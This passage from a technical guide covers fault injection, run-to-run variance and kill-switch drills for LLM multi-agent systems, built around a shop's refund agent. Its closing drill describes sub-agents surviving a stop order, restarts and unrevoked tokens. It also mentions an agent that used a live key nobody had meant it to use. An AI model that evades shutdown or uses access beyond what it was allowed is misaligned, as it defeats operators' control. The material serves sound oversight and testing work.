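Individual faults reduced success by much more than these averages. According to AgentChaos, a single fault early in the run lowered success by up to 83.87 points in a system whose agents work in sequence, because every later agent depends on the first one's output. Compound faults lowered MapCoder's success by up to 86.36 points.

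Truncation did the most harm of the six basic faults. Agents usually noticed server errors and timeouts and tried again, but they passed on truncated and empty replies as if they were complete. Among the faults in reply text, only garbled text lowered scores by less than 7 points. This agrees with Iannillo's earlier finding that agents ignore obviously garbled tool output.

Truncation was also the hardest fault to diagnose, with the diagnostic methods identifying it correctly in only 4.3% of cases. Across all faults, fixed rules identified the type about 52% of the time and a language model about 47%. Unlike a fault that produces an error message, truncation leaves no trace of the two lines missing from the refund plan. A developer who read the plan might reasonably conclude that the model plans badly and pay for a better one, which would not help.

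### Agents that check each other

AgentChaos changes what the model service returns. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, also inject faults into the agents' instructions and the messages they exchange. Their 15 fault types use three methods:

- They change instructions, for example by giving one agent two conflicting roles or by making the user's request vague.
- They intercept an agent's output and alter it. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rewrites the text so that it stays plausible but contains, say, a false fact or a plan that cannot work.
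- They change where messages go, by duplicating them, returning them to the sender or sending them to the wrong agents.

Jia and colleagues tested three teams, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends doubtful answers back for revision. Camel is a pair of agents that shop on a simulated website. The main measure is a robustness score:

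robustness score = tasks solved despite the fault / tasks solved without it

When a fault made the plan unworkable, MetaGPT's score fell as low as 43.84%, while Table-Critic's stayed above 89% because its judge detected the errors and had them corrected. When the fault removed important information, Camel scored about 67% and MetaGPT more than 90%. MetaGPT keeps all messages in a shared store, where later agents can look up what they are missing. Such a store would let the shop's reviewer read the original refund request, but it would not restore the planner's missing lines.

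MetaGPT still scored above 93% when messages were duplicated or misdirected, because ordinary code filters out these messages before an agent receives them. The other two teams have no message system in which to inject these faults.

Damaged instructions did the most harm. In a fault called Blind Trust, Jia and colleagues told an agent to accept another agent's work without checking it, then put an error into that work. MetaGPT scored 0%. Table-Critic scored 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.32% with GPT-5, the stronger model. GPT-5 followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked the work anyway. A less obedient model might also ignore a legitimate instruction, such as Lemkin's code freeze, so the shop would do better to put the check in ordinary code, which no instruction to the model can switch off.

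The comparison between teams is weaker than these figures suggest, because each team did a different kind of task. Table-Critic answered questions about tables and MetaGPT wrote programs, which may partly explain Table-Critic's advantage. A vague request can also make success impossible. If the injector changes "sort by revenue descending" to "organize the data appropriately", the best response is to ask the user, but that would not complete the task.

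Jia and colleagues also ran each task only once per condition. Suppose a team solves each task in 80% of runs. In two runs without faults, it would solve about 80 of 100 tasks the first time and about 64 of those 80 the second time. The robustness score would be 80% even though no faults had been introduced. The problem is probably small for MetaGPT with GPT-5, which solved 99% of its tasks without faults, but it could be large for Camel, which solved fewer than 40%.

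### A second route for the evidence

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three team structures the same 100 tasks, so their comparison isolates the effect of structure better. The tasks covered shopping, website administration, Reddit, software repairs and office work. With three models and three repetitions per condition, the study totalled more than 29,000 runs.

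In the Sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, which finds the evidence and sends it to a verifier. The verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. In the Hierarchical team, a supervisor instructs the worker and checks the evidence itself. The Flat team follows the same sequence as the Sequential team, but the worker also sends its evidence directly to the agent that decides.

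Zhou and colleagues introduced faults into messages in transit between agents. In the main experiment, one fault lost the request to the worker. Five others caused the worker's evidence to arrive incomplete, altered, out of date, too late or not at all. Of 15,882 runs in which a fault occurred, 80.2% failed. The Flat team succeeded in 53.0% of its runs, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical.

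Most of this advantage follows from the design. The Flat team's second route carries a copy of the evidence that the worker made before the fault, and five of the six faults affected only the other copy. When the fault came before the worker had any evidence to copy, the three teams' success rates differed by less than 0.7 points. In a smaller test where the fault reached both routes, all 18 Flat runs failed. A second route therefore helps only if the same fault is unlikely to affect both. For example, if the shop's planner sends its shortened plan to the coder and the reviewer separately, both get the same wrong plan.

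Some teams recovered lost information without a second route because they had another chance to get it. In the administration tasks, the worker looked at web pages repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which one of these observations was lost. In 82 of them, the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed.

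The failure rates are also high partly because the definition of success was strict. For some tasks, a run succeeded only if the final answer rested on evidence that had arrived intact. In one Reddit task, the team gave the right answer, but the run counted as a failure because the verifier had accepted a message with three required fields missing. This standard suits a payment, where the shop needs to know why the agent paid, but it makes faults look more harmful than a check of the answer alone would.

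### Which failures stay silent

Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failed runs. In 20.7% of these, the team carried on without any immediate sign of failure. The share depended on the fault:

| Fault | Failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrived incomplete | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrived with its meaning altered | 26.3% |
| Old evidence arrived in place of new | 10.0% |
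| Request to the worker was lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence was lost or missed its deadline | 0% |

A program can detect that an expected message is missing, but it has no such signal when a readable message arrives with half its content gone, as happened to the shop's refund plan.

A second route does little to reduce silent failures. In matched runs with complete records, the Flat team failed in 32.1% of cases and the Sequential team in 94.6%, but silent failures occurred in 16.6% of the Flat team's runs and 17.6% of the Sequential team's. They made up about half of the Flat team's failures. An operator who adds a second route may therefore see far fewer failures in the logs while almost as many go unnoticed.

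Changing the model made less difference than changing the structure. Among runs attempted with every combination, switching models recovered 0.2% to 4.5% of failures, while switching to Flat recovered 19.3% to 27.0%. The range for Flat again depends on how often the faults leave the second route unaffected.

### Two kinds of protection

In a separate experiment with 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two protections. The first resends lost messages and ignores duplicates, much as an idempotency key does for a payment. The second checks whether the evidence contains what the task requires, and fetches it again if something is missing or inconsistent. Of 106 failures, the first protection rescued 67.9% and the second rescued the other 32.1%, with no overlap, so a team needs both.

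Fetching fresh evidence worked only when the fault did not also affect the new delivery. In one test of the Sequential team, the two protections together rescued all 18 runs when only the first delivery was damaged, and none when the fault also affected the replacement. Sending another copy of damaged evidence did not help, because the copy contained the same mistake.

The shop could apply the second protection by starting every plan with the number of steps it contains. Ordinary code would count the steps at each handover and request the plan again if any were missing. This would catch a truncated plan, but not one where the planner's model left out a step and gave a number that matched the steps it wrote.

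The check is also useful when a run seems to succeed. In one test without protection, the Flat team completed every run, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. An operator who looked only at final results would have missed this and might have been surprised when the second route failed.

### Where the three studies agree

All three studies found that teams of agents working in a single line were fragile, and that a better or different model did not reliably fix this. They also suggest the same remedy, which is to give an agent later in the line access to correct information that the fault has not affected, whether through a judge, a shared store or a second route.

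Their percentages are harder to compare. Suppose a team's success rate falls from 80% to 40%. AgentChaos would report a loss of 40 points, and Jia and colleagues would report a robustness score of 50% if every task solved with the fault had also been solved without it. Zhou and colleagues also calculate the share of previously successful runs that a fault spoils, which is roughly 100% minus the robustness score. By that measure, the Sequential and Hierarchical teams kept about 3% of their successes, and the Flat team kept 38% to 63%, depending on the model.

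Even on the same scale, the teams cannot be ranked, because the faults they faced were too different. MetaGPT's score above 93% for message faults does not show that it would have done well in Zhou and colleagues' tests, because it had to ignore extra messages, whereas their teams had to work with messages missing. The most harmful fault also changed with the task. In the Flat team, altered evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs, while incomplete evidence caused 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of repairs to fail. Operators therefore need to inject several kinds of fault into their own tasks.

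### Finding the fault afterwards

To diagnose a failure, an operator needs a record of every step. Many systems record each run as a trace, divided into spans. Each span stores the timing and details of one operation, such as a model reply, a tool call or a message. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that records traces in a widely used open format and can inject faults at the points it records. For instance, it can truncate a message between a planner and a coder and mark the change on that message's span. Runs with and without the fault have the same kinds of span, so a developer can compare them side by side.

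Seyedghorban and colleagues tested the tool with one-second delays on 30 programming tasks, with five runs each. They divided the extra running time by the length of the delay and called the result amplification. In a simple team of a planner and a coder, delaying one message lengthened the run by about 1.3 seconds on average, an amplification of 1.3. In ChatDev, a larger team that designs, writes and tests software, the average amplification was 59.2, but the median was 6.6.

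Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small delay cascading through later steps. But a delay doesn't usually change the text the models receive, and the large gap between average and median means a few very slow runs account for much of the result. Ordinary variation between runs could explain part of it. The test covered only delays, so it doesn't show how well the traces reveal a truncated message.

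Even a detailed trace can be hard to interpret. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentChaosBench, a benchmark of 275 traces from five teams of agents. Of these, 250 contain one of ten faults, including failed or slow tools, altered tool output and tasks sent to the wrong agent. Zhang and colleagues removed the labels and asked language models to identify each fault.

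DeepSeek-v4-pro, the only frontier model tested, identified the fault type correctly in 62 of 250 cases (24.8%). Smaller models did so in 13.6% to 19.2% of cases. Guessing among the ten types would give about 10%. No model identified both the type and the location in more than 22% of cases. The results do not show how well other frontier models, or a person with good tools, would do.

The task was also difficult for reasons unrelated to the models' ability. The models received a condensed trace, in which a line of 245 characters could replace a span of almost 14,000, so some of the evidence may have been missing. Some faults are also very hard to recognise from one run. A tool error leaves an error status, but altered output looks normal unless the reader knows what the tool should have returned.

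Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the models a trace of the same task without the fault. With this trace, models recognised up to 55 percentage points more of the oversized replies, and did better on some delays and misdirected tasks. It did not help them recognise a bypassed guardrail, where the system allows a request that it should have blocked. Whoever reads the trace has to know the rule and judge whether the request breaks it.

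A trace may also lack the information needed to find where a fault began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests this with 108 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair update the wrong record in the same way, but the mistake enters at a different component in each run. If nothing in the traces distinguishes the two origins, the operator would have to record more data, because a better diagnostic model would not help.

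For the refund code, the shop should record the full text of every message at both ends. If the planner's model service logged three steps and the planner's program received one, the fault occurred between them. If the shop has only the program's record, it can compare the plan with one from an earlier successful run. But a working planner may write two steps in one run and four in another, so the shop would need several successful runs to know whether a one-step plan is unusual.

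## Repeating a test when the agent behaves differently each time

Suppose the online shop injects a payment timeout and its refund agent checks with the bank. The same agent might pay the customer twice on the next run, so one good result doesn't show that it handles timeouts well. The shop has to repeat the test, and the number of runs it needs depends on how much the agent's results vary and how small a problem the shop wants to find.

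### How much results vary

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents' scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The study tested 12 combinations of three models, two agent programs and two randomness settings, running each combination ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in total. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer changes a prompt and success rises from 31% to 33% in a single test, the rise may therefore be due to chance.

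Results on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

The amount of variation also depends on the agent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on each of 50 tasks done through a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. Astra solved 42 tasks every time, failed six every time and had mixed results on the other two. *AgentLens* (2026) used GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because its results were likely to vary. The model passed 15 of 32 coding scenarios in all five runs, failed one in all five and had mixed results on the other 16. The shop therefore has to measure its own agent's variation.

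*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation with a consistency score. If *p* is the share of successful runs on a task, the agent's consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Averaged over the 50 tasks, Astra's consistency would be about 0.97. An agent that failed every run would score 1, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate.

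### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At 0, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

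The difference comes from the way servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size changes with demand, and the software may divide up long sums differently for different sizes. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,230. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds 8 to 1,230 and rounds 1,238 to 1,240. In a language model, much smaller differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks.

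The refund agent's next step can therefore depend on how many other customers the model provider is serving at that moment. One different word may be enough to change the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same programming task at temperature 0 that were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the model wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

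Temperature 0 can also make an agent worse. In one of the two agent programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at 0, and its scores varied just as much between runs at 0 as at 1. Testing an agent at 0 is therefore not a reliable way to measure how it will perform at 1.

### What identical replies cost

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem on its own servers by making the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical, but the change increased the time for a separate speed test with a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. This mode also accepts a random seed, so developers can repeat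 a run exactly at higher temperatures.

The slowdown can be much greater for large models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, report that a set of 300 requests took 124 seconds in a deterministic mode and 37 seconds without it. Their system keeps the faster arithmetic and fills each batch to a constant size while the model generates text. It handled 15% to 324% more text per second than the slower mode. Determinism may also slow down other users' requests. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that required a repeatable reply slowed down the whole batch of eleven and cut the server's output by 56%.

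Even these modes don't always give identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared, bit for bit, the scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, the deterministic mode of vLLM, another widely used program, matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, the modes of both vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches in every kind of test, for example when the server processed a long prompt in pieces. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text. Qin and colleagues also built a system whose scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and used software to check a proof that they would match under stated assumptions.

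A team that rents its model can rarely use any of this. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers either offer no control over the seed or do not keep results the same when they change their systems. Even if the team ran the model on its own servers, a new type of chip or a software update could change the replies, and the agent's tools would also have to return identical results.

Deterministic serving is most useful for reproducing a failure while a developer looks for its cause, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It cannot show how often the agent fails. Suppose the refund agent pays twice after 5% of timeouts. If the shop repeats one request with one seed, it will see a double payment either every time or never, and a different order number could reverse the result. To estimate the failure rate, the shop has to try many seeds and many requests.

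### Eight successes in a row

If the refund agent handles a particular request correctly in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, its pass^8 (the probability of eight successes in a row) is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%

The shop can estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs by looking at every possible group of *k* runs and counting the groups in which all of them succeeded. With *c* successes in *m* runs, the share of such groups is

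C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Four successes in five runs give C(4, 2) / C(5, 2) = 6 / 10, so pass^2 is about 60%. For a set of tasks, the shop does this for each one and takes the average.

Raising the overall success rate to the power of *k* is quicker but often badly wrong, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the agent always handles nine out of ten types of request correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. Its overall success rate is 90%, and so is its pass^8, because repeating a request never changes the result. Real agents fall between this extreme and equally difficult tasks:

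| Agent | Success on one run | Five in a row, if all tasks were equally hard | Five in a row, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (*cua-speedrun*) | 87.2% | 50% | 84% |
| Devstral-2 (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 63.5% | 10% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 34.4% | 0.5% | 15.5% |

The 43% still applies when eight customers each send a request of a random type. Each has a 10% chance of sending the type that always fails, so the probability that all eight get the right refund is 43%. The measured pass^8 of 90% applies to one request repeated eight times. From it, the shop can also see that retrying a failed request would be useless and that it should repair the tenth type.

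All eight runs of a task may also fail for the same reason, such as an overloaded order system or a mistake that an early run saved to memory and later runs read. The shop should clear the agent's memory between runs and spread the tests over several days.

### Does one design recover better than another?

In Gupta's tests with injected faults, the ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and the Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67.3%). The difference is 13.5 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much such a difference would vary by chance if someone repeated the experiment, is

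√(0.809 × 0.191 / 47 + 0.673 × 0.327 / 52) ≈ 0.087, or 8.7 points

The approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from −3.5 to +30.5 points. ReAct could be much better than Reflexion at recovering from faults, or slightly worse, so the data do not establish which design recovers better. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every fault as independent, although one run could contain several faults and all the runs used the same 20 tasks.

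The shop can avoid an inconclusive test by calculating the number of runs beforehand. To detect a fall in success from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each condition needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.84 comes from limiting false alarms to 5% of cases and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). For a fall from 97% to 88%, roughly what Gupta found after rewording requests, *n* is 7.84 × 0.135 / 0.0081, or about 130 runs in each condition. Detecting a fall from 97% to 95% would take about 1,500 runs in each condition.

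Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine complete passes through the 500 tasks for each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

### Why repeating the same tasks adds little

Gupta's 160 runs at each level of rewording may be too few, because they covered only 20 tasks, with eight runs for each. If a new wording misleads the agent in one task, all eight runs of that task may fail, but they reveal only one weakness.

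The intraclass correlation measures this overlap. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that researchers report it with their scores. With *m* runs of each task and a correlation of *ρ*, a total of *n* runs is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent runs. In the Astra experiment, nearly all the variation was between tasks, and the published counts give a correlation of about 0.93. Its 250 runs are therefore worth 250 / (1 + 4 × 0.93), or about 53. They say little more about Astra's success on new tasks than one run of each of 53 different tasks would.

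A shop that wants to know how its agent will handle next month's requests should therefore add new requests to the test before repeating old ones. It still needs some repetition, because running each request once cannot show which requests get different results from run to run.

### Failures too rare to appear

The most expensive failures may never occur during a test. If the agent makes a double payment in 1% of runs, the probability of seeing none in 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A clean result therefore sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with no failures in *n* independent runs is the *p* for which

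(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Unless *n* is small, this gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could still be 3%, which would mean nine wrong payments a day for a shop with 300 refunds a day. The shop would need 3,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

Xu's interrupted-action experiment found no repeated effects in 200 trials with the full set of safeguards. By the same rule, the upper limit on the rate of repeated effects would be 1.5% if the trials were independent. But the trials reused model replies from only 24 invented cases. If each case counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 12%.

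Fault injection makes rare failures much easier to find. Suppose one real payment in 1,000 times out, and the agent pays twice after 5% of timeouts. It would then pay twice in one of every 20,000 ordinary runs, but in one of every 20 runs with an injected timeout. If 300 injected timeouts cause no double payment, the upper limit on double payments is 1% of timeouts, or one in 100,000 payments. This holds only if the injected timeouts resemble real ones and the shop's estimate of one in 1,000 is right.

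### Pairing runs with and without the fault

The shop can learn more from the same number of runs by giving the agent each request twice, once with the fault and once without, from the same starting data. Suppose it does this with 100 difficult requests and has the order system return incomplete data in the runs with the fault. (These figures are invented.)

| | Correct with the fault | Wrong with the fault |
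|---|---|---|
| **Correct without it** | 48 | 12 |
| **Wrong without it** | 2 | 38 |

The success rate falls from 60% to 50%. If the shop treats the runs as two unrelated groups of 100, the 95% interval for the fall is −4 to 24 points, so it cannot rule out that the fault had no effect. Pairing the runs by request accounts for some requests being harder than others. The result was the same in 86 pairs. Of the other 14, 12 got worse and two got better. If the fault had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. With pairing, the 95% interval narrows to 3 to 17 points.

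Pairing cannot show that the fault caused the change in any one pair, because two runs without a fault can also end differently, as they often did in Kraishan's tests. The shop can run each request a third time, again without the fault, to see how often results change by chance.

### Replaying recorded replies

The shop can save the model's replies from one run and have the agent's program reuse them in later tests instead of querying the model again. The repeated runs cost almost nothing and follow the same path, so any change in the result must come from the surrounding software or the outside systems. Xu reused recorded replies for this reason.

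Recordings also preserve unusual mistakes. If the model once wrote a refund as "forty pounds" and the payment tool crashed because it expected a number, the shop can feed that reply to every new version of the program.

But a recording cannot show how the model reacts to a fault. Suppose the recorded run has a payment request followed by an email confirming the refund. If the shop injects a timeout, the recording still supplies the email, while the live model might check with the bank or pay again. The shop can use the recording to test whether the payment service recognises a repeated request, but not to measure how often the agent would make one.

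Combining the two methods tests the reaction more cheaply. The program replays the recording up to the payment, injects the timeout, and then queries the live model. The shop can do this 50 times without paying for the earlier model calls again. The 50 runs would still cover only one route to the timeout, and the model might react differently after a longer conversation or a different order.

### Checking results and forbidden actions

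A test that requires an exact sequence of steps would reject many correct runs. In *cua-speedrun*, Astra correctly cleaned up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet in all five runs, but took seven, six, five, six and two batches of actions. In the shortest run, it filled the whole column with one formula. A check of the finished spreadsheet accepts all five runs.

The shop should also list actions that no run may take, such as paying more than the order total or deleting a customer's record, and search the tool gateway's log for them. A run can end in the right state after doing something forbidden. For example, the agent could pay the wrong customer, cancel the payment and then pay the right one.

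Forbidden actions need to be counted separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a good average.

Ordinary code should make these checks where possible, because a model used as a judge adds its own variation. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a judge scored the same recorded runs three times. The standard deviation of its success rates was 0.8 to 0.95 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 points when the agents ran again. Both variations are small, but together they make it harder to detect a fault that has only a slight effect.

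Neither check shows whether the agent made a good decision. An agent that repeats every payment after a timeout gets the right result whenever the first payment failed, so the tests also need timeouts where the first payment went through.

### Stopping an expensive test early

If each run takes an hour, the shop may want to stop before completing 130 in each condition if the answer seems obvious after 20. But checking repeatedly and stopping once the difference looks significant raises the chance of a false alarm. With five checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the overall chance is about 14%. The shop can limit this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. If it allows a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of the five, the overall chance cannot exceed 5%.

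A more efficient method is the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the shop knows from long experience that its agent succeeds in 97% of ordinary runs, and wants to know whether a fault reduces this to 88%. It keeps a score that starts at 1 and updates it after every run with the fault:

- After a failure, it multiplies the score by 0.12 / 0.03 = 4, because a failure is four times as likely if the success rate is 88%.
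- After a success, it multiplies the score by 0.88 / 0.97, or about 0.91.
- If the score reaches 16, it stops and concludes that the fault does harm. If the score falls to 0.21, it stops and concludes that the fault does not reduce success to 88%.

These limits keep the chance of a false alarm to about 5% and the chance of missing a real fall to about 20%. Two failures at the start or 17 successes in a row would end the test. It would take roughly 25 to 30 runs on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 38. Both are far below 130 because the shop treats the 97% as known and looks only for a fall. If the provider has updated the model since the shop measured that figure, the shop may blame the fault for a change in the model.

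Stopping a test early also gives a poor estimate of the failure rate. Suppose the shop ends a test at the first double payment, which is sensible because one is enough to show that something needs repair. If the double payment happens on the fourth run, the true rate could be anything from under 1% to about 70%. After repairing the agent, the shop has to count clean runs from zero again, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

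## Testing the kill switch: a worked drill

An organization with a kill switch still has to test it on its own agents. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a useful example because its documentation covers both a kill switch and chaos tests. Microsoft (2026) announced the open-source toolkit in April 2026. The package with the kill switch is a public preview, so its details may change.

### What the toolkit's switch stops

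An operator or a program triggers the switch by naming one agent, its current session and one of six reasons, such as a manual order or repeated breaches of a rate limit. Microsoft's tutorial *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* includes an example that kills an agent automatically when it has had more than ten requests rejected or its anomaly score reaches 10. The score is the agent's call rate divided by the expected rate, and it rises further if the agent tries to use functions above its privilege level.

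This would not catch the refund agent. The expected rate in the example is 10 calls a second, so two wrong payments a minute would score about 0.003. An employee would still have to notice them.

The switch also relies on the operator's code to stop the agent. Under Microsoft's draft specification, *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), the operator registers this code as a callback. If the callback is missing, crashes or takes longer than five seconds (the default limit), the toolkit records "terminated = false" and the agent may still be running. A callback that waits for the current refund to finish could easily exceed that limit.

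The tutorial's first example registers no callback but describes the agent as terminated. Under the specification, the result would be "terminated = false", so a team that copied the example might have a switch that only writes a log entry. The specification also requires the toolkit to remove the agent from the switch after every attempt, even a failed one, so a second attempt might have no callback to run unless the team registers it again.

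The documentation is also inconsistent about unfinished work. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, the package's main page, says that substitute agents will take over unfinished steps "without data loss". The tutorial says the preview has no such handover and instead rolls back every unfinished step. But the program that triggers the switch has to list those steps, and in the example each entry contains only two identifiers and no instructions for undoing the step. If a step is marked "compensated", the shop should check with the payment service whether the payment went out and, if so, whether it was reversed.

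Each call names only one agent, so the shop also has to make a separate call for each sub-agent. Quarantine can't replace these calls yet because, according to the specification, the toolkit can record a quarantine but does not enforce it.

### What the four chaos tests check

Microsoft's *Chaos Testing Your AI Agents with Agent SRE* describes four tests. The same rules apply in all of them: the agent may search the web and use a calculator, but it may not delete files or make more than 20 tool calls.

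| Test | What the code does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Makes 25 searches with a tool that waits 0.1 seconds each time | The first 20 succeed and the rules block the last five |
| Errors | Makes 20 permitted calls, each with a 30% chance of an error, and tries to delete three files | Some permitted calls fail, and the rules block every deletion |
| Policy conflict | Adds a second set of rules that allows deletion, at a lower priority | The rules still block deletion |
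| Resource exhaustion | Requests 30 searches in quick succession | The rules allow 20 and block ten |

The latency test checks the same cap on calls as the fourth test. It has no time limit, so it doesn't test a timeout. In the error test, no model receives the errors, so nothing can retry, give up or invent an answer.

All four test the program that applies the rules. They are worth running after every change, because a cap that lets through a twenty-first payment is a serious fault. But they don't test the model, sub-agents, credentials, outside services or the kill switch. They also cover little of what AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends in *Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*. AWS recommends testing breakdowns between agents, such as lost messages, and changes in the business around them, such as a late approval.

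A separate specification, Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), describes fuller experiments that inject faults such as contradictory instructions and deadlocks, in which agents wait for each other indefinitely. An example on PyPI, a public catalogue of Python software, slows the model down, makes some delegated tasks fail and ends the experiment if the success rate falls to 80%.

The shop should change two of the specification's defaults before using it. By default, an experiment affects all of the agent's traffic, and only an operator or a 30-minute limit can end it early. The pass mark is also too low for payments. An agent passes if it keeps 90% of its normal success rate, so one that normally succeeds 97% of the time could fall to 87.3% and still pass. With 300 refunds a day, that would raise failures from 9 to 38.

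Other tools test a running agent. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* describes one that injects faults into tool calls and model replies. Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents, has a tool that shuts down either an agent the operator names or one picked at random. According to the documentation page *Chaos Engineering*, Bernstein should then detect the loss and finish the task without saving the same work twice. This is close to the opposite of a kill-switch drill, because the test passes if the work resumes by itself, while a team that has just stopped a misbehaving agent needs the work to stay stopped.

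### Planning the drill

Suppose the refund agent now has two sub-agents, a checker that looks up orders and a payer that makes payments. All three run in a copy of the shop's system, together with the queue, the scheduler and the supervisor that restarts crashed processes. The numbers in this drill are illustrative.

1. State the expected result. Within 60 seconds of the order to stop, payments have ceased, all three agents have ended and none has restarted. The shop can also account for every refund that was under way.
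2. Measure normal operation. The agents work through 40 invented requests for 20 minutes without a stop. They settle about two a minute, 97% of them correctly. Without this baseline, a quiet payment log could just mean that the agents were slow that day.
3. Limit the damage. Payments go to a test account with no real money in it, and staff search the machine for live keys, since PocketOS's agent found one that nobody had meant it to use. An observer will switch off the machine if payments continue for two minutes after the order.
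4. Choose the moment. A program picks a random time between the fifth and fifteenth minutes and pages the employee on call, who does not know it in advance.
5. Decide who gives the order. The employee on call can stop all payments without asking anyone. A named deputy takes over if there is no answer within five minutes.
6. Carry out the stop. The employee follows the shop's written procedure while the observer takes the measurements. If everything stops, the observer watches for another 30 minutes in case a scheduled job or an automatic retry starts the agents again.
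7. Repair what failed and repeat the drill from a fresh copy, so that a process left over from one drill does not distort the next.

AWS similarly advises customers to write down the acceptable recovery time before each failure test, so that the test clearly passes or fails. It also uses these tests to practise written procedures and the team's response under time pressure.

### Measuring what is still running

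The shop should take its measurements from the outside systems where it can, because the toolkit's record covers only the agent named in the order. Suppose the first drill produces these illustrative results:

| Measure | How the observer gets it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time from order to last effect | Payment service's log | 95 seconds |
| Processes still alive after 60 seconds | List of processes on every machine | 3 |
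| Credentials still valid after 60 seconds | A harmless request with each one, such as reading a balance | 1, the payment token |
| Queued jobs | Count at the order and at the end | 23, then 20 |
| Restarts | Supervisor program's log | 1 |
| Actions of unknown outcome | Unfinished entries in the action ledger | 1 |

The drill has failed, although the toolkit would correctly report that it terminated the refund agent. The order named only that agent, so the checker and the payer kept running. After 20 seconds the supervisor program treated the missing process as a crash and started a replacement, which took three more jobs from the queue. The payer settled two of them before its token expired, and the payment service refused the third. The observer then switched off the machine.

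The action whose outcome was unknown was a payment that the first refund agent had handed to the payer just before the order. The payment service's log shows that the payer made the payment, but the agent ended before it could record the result.

Based on these measurements, the procedure should first pause the scheduler and disable restarts, then name all three agents and revoke the payment token. Shorter token lifetimes would limit the loss if revocation fails. The shop should also record how long the employee took to answer the page and give the stop order, since that delay is part of the time it takes to stop the agents.

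### Repeating the drill with the stop path broken

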